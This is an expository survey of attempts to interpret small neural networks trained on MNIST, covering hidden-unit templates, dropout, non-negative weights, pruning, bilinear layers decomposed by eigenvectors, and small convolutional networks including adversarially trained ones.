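Introductions to neural networks often suggest that hidden units detect parts of digits. In his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen describes a network with one hidden layer of 15 units and asks the reader to imagine that four of them each detect one piece of a 0. If all four are on, the image is probably a 0. Nielsen uses this to explain why ten outputs work better than four that encode the digit in binary, since a bit has no obvious connection to a shape. He presents it as a supposition and warns that a trained network need not work this way.

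Even the units Nielsen imagines are less specific than they sound. Each puts large weights on the pixels of its piece of the 0 and small weights on the rest, so a solid black square would turn on all four as reliably as a 0 does. A unit also needs negative weights around the stroke to respond to the stroke and not to any ink in the area.

scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example from a widely used machine learning library, trains a network with 40 hidden units and plots 16 of their templates. They are mostly irregular light and dark patches, with few strokes or loops that a person could name. The network nevertheless classifies 95.3% of the test images correctly. Its training was short, with eight passes over 30% of the data, and the documentation notes that longer training would give much smoother weights. An earlier version of the example, with 50 units and the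 usual 60,000 training images, reached 97.0%. Some of the roughness in such plots is therefore due to haste, although a smooth patch is not necessarily any easier to name than a rough one.

Baek and colleagues claim more broadly that convolutional networks are at least somewhat interpretable, whereas fully connected networks, in which every unit takes every pixel as input, do not appear to be. They illustrate this with the speckled templates of a softmax regression, which has no hidden layer, so the example is weak evidence about hidden units. The general view that hidden units are unreadable seems to rest largely on many people having looked at plots like scikit-learn's.

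Training does not specifically favor stroke detectors. The loss depends only on the ten probabilities, so units that are meaningless individually do just as well if they produce the same logits. Networks may also store more features than they have units, which is called superposition, and a single template would then mix several features.

### The outgoing weights

Even if a unit's template shows a clear loop in the upper half of the image, the loop might be evidence for 9, for 8 and 9 together, or against 7, depending on the unit's ten outgoing weights. A network with 40 hidden units has 400 outgoing weights, which a reader has to combine with the templates.

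The brightness of a template is also a poor guide to the unit's importance. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every logit unchanged, because a ReLU's output scales with its input. The scikit-learn example draws all its templates on the same brightness scale, so a faint template could belong to one of the most influential units. Large outgoing weights don't show that a unit is important either, because only the differences between digits affect the softmax output, as with the templates of softmax regression. If all ten outgoing weights are equal, the unit raises every logit by the same amount and the predicted probabilities don't change.

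Yerrapati and colleagues plotted the outgoing weights of an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units. In the second layer, unit 3 has positive weights for the digits 3 and 6 and a negative one for 9, while unit 8 has a positive weight for 0 and a negative one for 3. They conclude that no digit depends on a single unit. This is common in such networks and makes the units hard to name. "Detects 3s" would be wrong for unit 3, and a name that fits its effect on 3, 6 and 9 would have to refer to something that 3 and 6 share and 9 lacks.

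### Dropout

Researchers have tried to make hidden units more readable by changing how the network trains. Ordinary training changes each weight to reduce the loss given what all the other units are currently doing. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) argue in *Dropout* that a unit may therefore end up fixing other units' mistakes and have no sensible role of its own, which they call co-adaptation. Dropout prevents this by disabling randomly chosen hidden units, typically half of them, for each training image. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced the method, explains that a hidden unit then cannot rely on other units being present.

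Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation h, and a logit should receive a total of 2h from them. Outgoing weights of 1 and 1 achieve this, and so do 5 and −3, where the second unit partly cancels the first. If dropout disables each unit independently half of the time, the first pair contributes 0, h, h or 2h, and the second 0, 5h, −3h or 2h. Both average h, but the variance is 0.5h² for the first pair and 8.5h² for the second. For outgoing weights v₁ and v₂, the variance is ¼h²(v₁² + v₂²), so dropout discourages large weights that offset each other. Srivastava and colleagues derive the general result for linear regression with squared error, where dropout acts on average as a penalty on the squared weights, each scaled by the size of its input.

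"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" compares the templates learned by two autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input image, on MNIST. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and one of them used dropout. The two reproduced test images about equally well. Individual units in the network with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image, while those in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful. Dropout also lowered the average activation from about 2.0 to 0.7, with most activations close to zero. With fewer active units, a reader has fewer templates to add up for each image.

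Dropout does not reduce accuracy. In a larger MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, Srivastava and colleagues measured error rates of 1.05% and 1.25% with dropout, depending on what they combined it with, and between 1.35% and 1.62% with other forms of regularization. They reported that a network with dropout takes two to three times as long to train as a standard one.

The autoencoder comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about readable classifiers. An autoencoder has one output per pixel, so a unit's outgoing weights also form a picture. Its task also rewards units that correspond to visible pieces of an image, whereas a classifier only has to get the digit right. In addition, Srivastava and colleagues judged the templates by eye.

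Dropout had the opposite effect when they trained restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn the distribution of the images without labels, again with 256 hidden units. The standard version already had sharply defined, stroke-like features, and dropout made them coarser. Dropout also wouldn't reduce the cancellation in |x₁ − x₂|. Units A and B are never on at the same time, so neither is correcting the other.

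### Non-negative weights

Forbidding negative weights prevents cancellation more directly. Ink can then only raise a hidden unit's activation, and a hidden unit can only raise a logit. Chorowski and Zurada (2015) tested this on MNIST and Reuters news articles in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*. They reason that people understand complex structures by relating them to simpler concepts they already know, and they report that the constraint makes a network's operation more interpretable. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) connects the idea to non-negative matrix factorization, which describes each image as a sum of parts, with no subtraction.

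The constraint also limits what the network can compute. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, as with the ReLU, adding ink to a pixel cannot lower any output. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) uses non-negative weights to guarantee this. No single output of such a network can compute |x₁ − x₂|, because adding ink to the second pixel to go from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the function's value from 1 to 0.

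A classifier has several outputs, however, and compares them. Suppose that the two pixels are black or white and that the classes are "different" and "same". Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The first hidden unit, h₁, counts the inked pixels, and the second, h₂, is on only if both pixels have ink. The logit for "different" is h₁, and the logit for "same" is 2h₂ + ½.

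| Pixels | h₁ | h₂ | Logit for "different" | Logit for "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2½ |

The correct class gets the larger logit every time, and no weight is negative (the bias of −1 is allowed because it multiplies no input). Both hidden units are easy to name. But the subtraction now happens in the comparison between the two logits. When the second pixel gets ink, the logit for "different" rises from 1 to 2, and the network changes its answer because the other logit rises more. Someone who read only the weights for "different" would think that ink on both pixels was the strongest evidence for it.

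Requiring non-negative weights in a network with one hidden layer restricts only the incoming weights. Softmax ignores anything common to all classes, so adding the same number to all ten outgoing weights of a hidden unit changes no probability. A large enough number therefore makes the outgoing weights of an ordinary network non-negative after training. In softmax regression, adding a large enough number to every weight in every template makes all the weights non-negative without changing the probabilities.

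That restriction is mild. Chorowski (2012), in *Learning understandable classifier models*, proves that a network without negative weights needs only three layers to divide any set of points into two classes in every possible way. In practice, the restriction also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in fully connected networks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a median test accuracy over ten runs of 98.39% for an unrestricted network and 98.30% for its monotone counterpart, with widely overlapping ranges. The drop was larger for a convolutional network, from 99.19% to 98.50%. Training required small initial weights, because activations can grow out of control when nothing cancels them. The 2018 autoencoder paper reports no loss in classification performance.

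So non-negative weights are practical, and they prevent one unit's contribution to a logit from cancelling another's. A reader still has to compare ten logits, each now a sum of positive evidence, and the choice between two digits still depends on the difference between their logits.

### Pruning until the network fits on a page

Dropout and non-negative weights change what the units respond to, while pruning reduces the number of connections a reader has to follow. In one MNIST experiment, researchers started with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each, or 26,432 weights excluding biases. They removed weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and retrained the network. They then drew the entire remaining computation as a graph, with a node for every addition, multiplication and ReLU.

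| Version | Weights kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 26,432 | over 95% |
| All layers pruned | 539 | 90.5% |
| Only the later layers pruned | about 95% of them | 93.5% |

With 539 weights, the graph still had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, and the researchers found it hard to learn anything from it. Drawing each first-layer unit's weights as a template made the graph much simpler. Some templates showed clear shapes, and others looked like random pixels. The researchers then pruned only the later layers. The resulting network had far more weights but a much simpler graph, because a template is one picture no matter how many weights it contains. They concluded that the number of weights is probably not the best measure of how interpretable a network is.

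Softmax regression reaches about 92% accuracy with 7,850 parameters, so the heavily pruned network performs worse than a model with no hidden layer, and the more readable version is only slightly better. Pruning at this level loses much of the accuracy that the hidden layers added. The approach also scales poorly. A small convolutional network pruned to 187 weights had only 80% accuracy, and the graph for the digit 7 alone had 1,659 nodes, because a filter with a single remaining weight still applies at every position in the image.

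One reader who studied the graph of the 93.5% network noticed that it identifies most digits by ruling out the others. Two first-layer units respond to ink in the centre, near the corners or at the extreme edges, where a 0 has none, and they lower the score for 0. Other units work similarly against 9 and 4. If s measures the evidence against a 4, such a unit contributes −ReLU(s) to the score for 4, which lowers the score when s is positive and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A detector for 4 would instead contribute ReLU(−s), which raises the score when s is negative and never lowers it. The logit for 2 is constant at −2.39, so the network chooses 2 when the other nine logits are all below that value. Since only differences between logits matter, the network loses nothing by using one digit as a fixed reference, and it saves the weights that would have led to that digit.

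The same reader proposed an explanation for how the network tells a 7 from a 1. The units that count against 1 respond strongly to the bottom end of a 7. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so centring it by mass pushes its lower end towards the bottom edge of the image. A 1 is balanced, so its ends stay further from the edges. Similarly, the tail of a 2 extends to the right into an area that a centred 3 never reaches. If this is correct, the network relies on how far the ink extends from the centre of mass and needs little information about whether a line is curved or where two lines meet. The reader offered this only as an impression from looking at the graph, but someone could test it by centring the digits by their outlines instead and seeing whether the accuracy drops.

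A person had to try individual digits and think about how the data set was made to find this strategy. The graph contained every step of the computation, but the accompanying description of its responses to particular images left out the role of centring. A complete description of a network can evidently leave a lot to discover, even when it can be drawn as a graph. The graph also describes only one network, and different starting weights might have led to different shortcuts.

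### Newer readings and how well they were tested

Recent work on small MNIST networks describes hidden units in other ways, some tested much more than others. Yerrapati and colleagues (September 2026) average all the training images that turn a hidden unit on and subtract the average of those that don't. They call the result a feature balance map. For the network with 64 and 16 hidden units, the maps show regions associated with the unit being on or off.

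These maps are patterns in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, not filters, so they may not show which pixels the unit reads. For example, a unit might read only one pixel, on the left side of the ring of a 0. Most images with ink there are 0s, 6s or other round digits, so their average will show a large part of a ring, although the unit responds only to that pixel. A unit can therefore have a digit-like balance map while detecting almost nothing digit-like. Erasing the rest of the ring from some test images would show that the unit ignores it, but Yerrapati and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report the network's accuracy or the effect of disabling any unit.

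The paper's claims about which digits a unit supports are better justified. The logits are weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so disabling unit j lowers the logit of digit k by exactly v_kj h_j, and this needs no experiment to confirm. A negative weight counts against a digit only if it is below the average of the unit's ten outgoing weights, so the paper should compare each weight with that average instead of relying on its sign.

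*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) includes interventions on an MNIST classifier. The classifier is LeNet, an early convolutional network with over 99% accuracy, and the interventions concern the fully connected hidden layer near its end. The paper rates how strongly each unit's activity counts for or against each digit. The experimenters changed the activations of the 20 units that counted most strongly for a digit to try to flip the prediction to that digit. They also intervened on the 20 units that counted most strongly against a digit, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. These interventions test whether a group of units has the stated influence on a digit's prediction, but not what any single unit responds to in the image, such as a stroke or a loop.

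In the 2026 paper, Yerrapati and colleagues record which units in the layer are on for each image as a string of zeros and ones. They collect the strings that occur for each digit and describe each collection by algebraic equations. The paper's most ambitious claim, stated as a theorem, is that an image belongs to a class exactly when its string satisfies that class's equations. This works in the XOR example because the string includes the two inputs themselves.

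For hidden units alone, the proof would also need to assume that no string occurs in two classes. The set of active units determines the effective templates, but not which of the ten logits is largest. For instance, with one hidden unit h = ReLU(x₁) and logits of h and ½, the largest logit changes when x₁ passes ½, although the unit is active both before and after. A second theorem guarantees that the equations stop changing once the sample is large enough. But 80 hidden units allow 2⁸⁰ strings, about 10²⁴, and the theorem doesn't show that 60,000 images are enough. Both problems arise because the units switch on and off. A hidden layer that multiplies pairs of weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU has no switches, so it can be described exactly by eigenvectors.

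## A bilinear hidden layer on MNIST

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) trained MNIST classifiers with a hidden layer that can be decomposed exactly. They removed the ReLU and gave each hidden unit two templates. The unit uses each template to compute a weighted sum of its inputs, then multiplies the two sums. Lee Sharkey, a coauthor, had proposed such bilinear layers in 2023 because linear algebra can describe everything they compute. The networks classify about 98% of the test images correctly, compared with 92% for softmax regression. They are an exception to Olah's observation that a single hidden layer makes an MNIST model very hard to understand.

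### From two templates to one matrix

If w_j and u_j are the two templates of hidden unit j, the unit computes

h_j = (w_j·x)(u_j·x) = Σ_i Σ_l w_ji u_jl x_i x_l.

Every term on the right is a product of two pixels with a fixed coefficient. The logit of digit k adds up the hidden units, each multiplied by its outgoing weight v_kj, so it is also a sum over pairs of pixels:

z_k = Σ_j v_kj h_j = Σ_i Σ_l q_il x_i x_l, where q_il = Σ_j v_kj w_ji u_jl.

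In matrix notation this is z_k = xᵀQ_k x, where Q_k has one row and one column per pixel. Each digit has a single matrix that applies to all images, because every unit always contributes. In a ReLU network, the effective templates depend on which units the image turns on.

Almost half of the coefficients in each matrix are redundant. Since x_i x_l and x_l x_i are the same number, only the sum q_il + q_li affects the logit, so coefficients of 1 and 0 have the same effect as ½ and ½, or 5 and −4. We can therefore replace both coefficients with their average, which makes the matrix symmetric and leaves every logit unchanged. For a 28 × 28 image, this leaves 307,720 independent coefficients per digit, which is too many to read one by one.

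Symmetric matrices have a convenient property, however. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, so that Qe = λe, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. According to the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, and it equals

Q_k = Σ_m λ_m e_m e_mᵀ.

Substituting this into the logit gives

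z_k = Σ_m λ_m (e_m·x)².

Each eigenvector works like a template. We multiply it by the image pixel by pixel, add up the products, square the sum and multiply by the eigenvalue. The result is that eigenvector's contribution to the logit, and it doesn't depend on the other eigenvectors. The contributions add up to exactly the logit that the network computes.

### Two pixels worked through

The simplest case is a network with two pixels and the output x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both pixels have ink. The symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are ½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The formula then gives

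x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Contribution of (1, 1) | Contribution of (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first eigenvector measures the total ink, and the second measures the difference between the pixels. When only one pixel has ink, their contributions cancel. Contributions can therefore still cancel in a bilinear layer, but the reader can see this in the list of contributions.

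The contrast |x₁ − x₂| shows the advantage of bilinear units over ReLU units more clearly. The ReLU network for this function had two units whose templates summed to zero. A single bilinear unit with both templates equal to (1, −1) computes (x₁ − x₂)², which equals |x₁ − x₂| when the pixels are 0 or 1. Its matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, so a reader sees a single template comparing the two pixels.

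Squaring also removes the sign, so an image that matches only the positive or only the negative part of an eigenvector makes a large contribution, while an image that matches both makes almost none. The sign of the eigenvector is arbitrary, and only the eigenvalue determines whether a match counts for or against the digit.

### Strokes, whole digits and edges

The MNIST network of Pearce and colleagues uses a linear map to compress the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, which feed into 512 bilinear hidden units and then ten logits. It has about 930,000 weights. Each digit has 512 eigenvectors, which the team converted back into pixel weights through the linear map and drew as images.

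For each digit, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue shows either a curve typical of that digit or something like the whole digit. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues are less intuitive, and mostly respond to strokes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve in the top right. The strongest single pattern counts against a 5, with an eigenvalue of −0.18, compared with 0.14 for the strongest positive one.

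Evidence against a digit can decide the classification. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 whose positive contributions were about equal for 5, 6 and 8. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8. The small pruned network with ReLUs also identified most digits by ruling out the others.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the top eigenvectors instead respond to edges in particular places, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. Because the response is squared, a template with a positive strip next to a negative one makes a large contribution if the image is bright on only one side of the edge, whichever side that is, and a small one if it is bright on both.

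Different training runs also lead to similar eigenvectors. The top eigenvectors of networks of the same size had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would typically score about 0.04, but any two blurred pictures of the same digit would score well above that. Networks with 30 to 1,000 hidden dimensions lost accuracy at a similar rate when the researchers discarded all but the first few eigenvectors.

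Pearce and colleagues say that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowers accuracy by 0.01%, which would be one test image in 10,000. The loss may be larger. Their plot of the losses is marked only down to 0.1%, and a forerunner of the paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reports a loss of less than 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit. Even with ten per digit, a reader has 100 pictures and 100 eigenvalues to look at. That is ten times as many pictures as for softmax regression, but they describe nearly everything the network does on the test set.

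As in softmax regression, only differences between digits affect the probabilities, so the eigenvectors of a single digit don't fully explain why the network preferred a 7 to a 1. To see why, a reader should decompose Q_7 − Q_1. *Weight-based Decomposition* describes a similar problem in a small language model. The eigenvectors for predicting the word "swim" mostly captured grammar that suits any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average for nine other verbs before decomposing.

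### Training with noisy images

The readability of these eigenvectors depends heavily on how the network was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five versions of the MNIST network, adding Gaussian noise to the input images and increasing its strength from one version to the next. On their scale, an average digit has a norm of about 0.3, and the strongest noise had a norm of 1. Noise that strong distorts a digit badly but leaves it recognizable.

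Without noise, the top eigenvectors had large weights on stray pixels near the border. As the noise increased, they looked more and more like digits. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% at the two lowest noise levels, 97.8% at the next and 97.2% at the strongest. Compared with no noise, moderate noise improved both readability and accuracy, while the strongest noise improved readability but slightly reduced accuracy.

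Few images have ink in the border pixels. A network can use one of these pixels to recognize an unusual training example, and a large weight there has almost no effect on any other image. But if each pixel receives independent noise of variance σ², the noise adds σ² Σ_i t_i² to the variance of the sum produced by a template with weights t_i. A weight on a pixel that is nearly always blank then disturbs the score on every training image, so shrinking it can lower the training loss.

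Pearce and colleagues compared several other ways of training:

| Change to training | Effect on the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| Black or white specks instead of Gaussian noise | Less readable, and lower accuracy |
| Smooth patches of noise | Worst of the three kinds of noise; border patterns remain |
| Weight decay | Fewer important eigenvectors, with little change in their appearance |
| Dropout | Little effect, even when disabling more than half of the units |
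| Shifting the digits by up to 7 pixels | Smoother, with the same stroke repeated in several positions |
| Rotating or blurring the digits | Broader or smoother; border patterns remain unless there is also noise |

This dropout result differs from the one in Srivastava and colleagues' autoencoder comparison, where dropout made the templates much more stroke-like. The researchers suspect that dropout might matter more in networks that are larger or have little spare capacity.

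The paper contradicts itself on whether noise reduces the number of eigenvectors a person has to read. The main text says it does. An appendix measures the number with the formula (Σ|λ_m|)²/Σλ_m², which gives 4 for four equal eigenvalues and close to 1 if one eigenvalue dominates. By this measure, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it. The appendix is more convincing because it reports a measurement. Noise seems to make each eigenvector's picture cleaner but increase the number of pictures a person has to read.

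*Weight-based Decomposition* added noise before every layer, which raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34% and removed the large border weights. Adding weight decay as well made the pictures cleaner still, but accuracy fell back to the level of the network trained with neither. So two networks with the same architecture, training images and accuracy can differ greatly in how readable their weights are. Readability was again judged by eye.

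### Masks that change the answer

To test whether the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions, Pearce and colleagues used them to construct masks, which are images that can be added to any input. They built the masks from the weights alone, without running the network or optimizing anything.

Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one to an image can also raise the image's match with another. Suppose that one eigenvector is (1, 0) and another is (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first to an image raises the image's match with the second by 0.6. Adding the mask (1, −0.75) instead raises the match with the first by 1 and changes the match with the second by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The researchers used the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse, to solve the same problem for the top ten positive eigenvectors.

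Even though the network had trained with noise, masks made from the top three eigenvectors for 3 lowered its accuracy much more than masks with the same pixel values in random order, and it misclassified more images as 3s. In a network trained without noise, a handmade mask that changed only the outermost pixels, which contain ink in less than 1% of images, also caused errors. The stray border weights therefore affect the answer, as in the 3-versus-7 model of Goodfellow and colleagues.

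That an eigenvector contributes to the logit follows from the algebra. The masks add that a few of these contributions are large enough to change the predicted digit. They do not show that a name such as "top stroke of a 5" is correct. The mask for 3 does not look like a 3, although the eigenvector does, so the network can answer "3" without seeing anything that a person would call one. (The researchers also used the method to recover a hidden labelling rule from a bilinear network's weights.)

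### Where the eigenvectors can mislead

The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so they may not match the strokes the network uses. Suppose that a logit is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are two overlapping strokes, each of length 1, with a·b = 0.6. Two hidden units could compute this, one with a as its template and the other with b. But a and b are not perpendicular, so they cannot both be eigenvectors. The eigenvectors are proportional to a + b, with eigenvalue 1.6, and a − b, with eigenvalue 0.4. A reader would see a blend of the strokes and their difference, but neither stroke alone. The decomposition is exact, but in this case the hidden units would be easier to read.

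An eigenvector can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one pattern. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, one eigenvector for the digit 1 shows a 1 with one slant in its positive part and a 1 with a different slant in its negative part. Because of the squaring, it responds to both, which is part of what makes the layer more powerful than a linear model. If the data set had small digits in any quarter of the image, Pearce and colleagues would expect a single eigenvector to contain different patterns for all four quarters.

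The top positive eigenvector for 1 is even more misleading, because the three images that activate it most strongly are all 4s. The researchers think that when the image is a 4, the top negative eigenvector, which responds to a horizontal line in the middle, cancels the positive eigenvector's contribution to the score for 1. Someone who named the positive eigenvector from its strongest images would call it a detector of 4s and would not understand why it raises the score for 1.

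The method also requires an output direction to explain. In a shallow digit classifier, each of the ten logits provides one, but a layer in the middle of a deep network has no labelled outputs. Pearce and colleagues tried finding directions from the weights alone. The most important one roughly separated digits with a vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal line, particularly 5, but the less important ones were harder to describe.

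Finally, the method does not apply to existing ReLU networks, so someone has to train a bilinear network instead, which can perform worse. CompInterp, an online tutorial by researchers who develop these methods, warns that bilinear networks do worse when data are scarce, because they stop improving after fewer passes through the data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) also says that bilinear layers sometimes do less well than the best current alternatives, and proposes a different activation function meant to preserve their readable structure.

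### More than one bilinear layer

With two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer becomes an output direction for the first, and each of these directions has its own set of eigenvectors. The 300-dimensional network in *Weight-based Decomposition* therefore has up to 300² = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, but most of the weight was in a few of them. For a 6, the paper reports sharp 6-like lines that raise the score and vague 6-like shapes that lower it. It suggests that the network rejects a sloppy imitation of a 6 because the imitation matches only the vague shapes, but it does not test this.

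Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, moved on to SVHN, a data set of house numbers from street photographs, converted to greyscale. A linear model gets only 23% of these digits right, while their network of three bilinear layers got about 85%. In the paper's comparison, bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers, although the abstract says they are as accurate as ordinary networks.

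Because the earlier method could not be used directly for three layers, Dooms and colleagues ranked the dimensions in each layer by their effect on the whole network's output. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Analysing each layer separately did not reveal this structure. The first two layers were nearly linear, since about 90% of the size of their matrices came from products with a constant input. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, and the resulting pictures looked like typical digits.

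This tracing is an approximation that works because the early layers do so little multiplication, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks with more complex interactions to be harder to interpret. Small contributions also mattered. For one 3 that resembled a 9, the largest positive contribution was for 9. The network chose 3 only because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9, so a reader who kept just the top few eigenvectors would have predicted the wrong digit.

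Later work has moved away from a few perpendicular directions. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a network's activations usually span all available dimensions, so a method that keeps only a few dimensions can miss much of their structure. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) looks for curved families of activations instead of isolated directions.

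Size is a further obstacle. Three bilinear layers on 256 inputs multiply up to eight inputs together, so a full table of coefficients would have 256⁸, or about 10¹⁹, entries per digit. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that such a table can be impractical to write out for deep networks, though it splits into smaller tables, one for each layer. The project's researchers are working on extending the methods to convolutional networks, according to its website, CompInterp (2025).

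## Small convolutional networks on MNIST

Olah thought convolutional classifiers of MNIST digits were perhaps slightly easier to understand than networks with one hidden layer, because their filters sometimes look nice. But nice-looking filters meet only the weakest standard of readability, and the filters of a small digit classifier hold few of its weights. Researchers have still worked out a good deal about two such networks. They found that the first layer of one does little more than adjust brightness. The other had learned a secret labelling rule, which two researchers found without looking at the filters.

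### What the filters of LeNet-5 can show

LeNet-5 is an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues reported that several American banks were already using it to read millions of checks a month. They argued that no learning method can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task, and they built this knowledge into the network's connections. A stroke looks the same wherever it appears, so the early layers are convolutional and don't have to learn to detect it separately at every position.

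The reference page *LeNet* (1998) breaks down a version with 61,706 parameters, which takes images of 32 × 32 pixels:

| Layer | Output | Weights per unit | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 6 channels of 28 × 28 | 25 | 156 | 0.3% |
| Second convolution | 16 channels of 10 × 10 | 150 | 2,416 | 3.9% |
| First dense layer | 120 units | 400 | 48,120 | 78.0% |
| Second dense layer | 84 units | 120 | 10,164 | 16.5% |
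| Output | 10 logits | 84 | 850 | 1.4% |

After each convolution, a pooling step averages every 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width. The page lists the 120-unit layer as a convolution, but its 5 × 5 filters cover the whole 5 × 5 input, so it is in effect fully connected, and Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* describes it that way. In the slightly different 1998 network, the second convolution left out some connections, and Kainz notes in *Deep Learning* that the output layer used radial basis functions, which score a class by how close the 84 activations are to a stored pattern.

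Each first-layer filter in LeNet-5 has 25 weights, and the network applies it at 28 × 28 = 784 positions. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of writing such a layer as a matrix. The first has a row for each filter, and the network multiplies it with every patch of the image. For LeNet-5 this matrix has 6 rows and 25 columns. The second has a row for each output and a column for each pixel, with copies of the filter shifted along the rows and zeros everywhere else. It has 4,704 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 4.8 million entries. Both give the same outputs, but the larger matrix makes it hard to see that the layer has only 150 different weights. A dense layer with as many outputs would have 4,704 different templates.

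Reusing the weights also prevents the speckle that always-blank pixels leave at the edges of softmax regression templates. If y_p is the output of a filter at position p, before any activation function, the gradient for one of its weights, w_s, is

∂L/∂w_s = Σ_p (∂L/∂y_p) x_{p+s},

where x_{p+s} is the pixel that this weight multiplies at position p. As the filter slides over a digit, each of its weights meets ink somewhere, so training adjusts all 25.

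But a 5 × 5 patch covers only 2.4% of the image, so a filter can show only an edge or a piece of a stroke. The upright of a 4 produces much the same response as a 1, and later layers distinguish the two digits by where the responses occur and how they combine. Each unit in the first dense layer has 400 weights, which a reader could arrange as sixteen 5 × 5 pictures, one for each channel of the second convolution. A bright spot in the seventh picture means that the unit responds to whatever channel 7 detects in that part of the image. To interpret the spot, the reader must first work out what channel 7 detects, and that channel combines six first-layer channels using 150 weights. The dense layers have no shared weights and contain 96% of the parameters, so most of the network is as hard to read as before.

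### A first layer that only thresholds

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found a digit network whose first layer can be described in one line. The network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, and a dense layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they altered the images using Goodfellow and colleagues' method, changing each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

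To make the network more robust, they trained it on altered images. For each training image x with label y, an attack searches for the change δ that raises the loss the most, and training then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε = 0.3.

The attack starts from a random point within these limits and takes 40 steps of size 0.01. The network trained this way correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered images and 89.3% of images altered by the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried on it.

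They then compared the weights of three networks, one from ordinary training and two from adversarial training with different random starting weights. In the ordinary network, no first-layer filter stood out from the others. The robust networks used only 3 of their 32 first-layer filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight α just multiplies the image by α. With a bias of −β and the ReLU, its output at each pixel is

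ReLU(αx − β),

which is zero for pixel values below β/α and rises steadily above that. An attack that can change pixels by at most ε therefore has no effect on this output wherever the pixel value is below β/α − ε.

A single threshold protects blank pixels but not inked ones, because lowering a pixel from 1 to 0.7 still lowers the output. Two thresholds can protect both. Suppose two filters have thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other.

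| Pixel | Value x | ReLU(x − 0.3) | ReLU(x − 0.7) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank, raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full ink | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Full ink, lowered by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Grey, lowered by 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey, raised by 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

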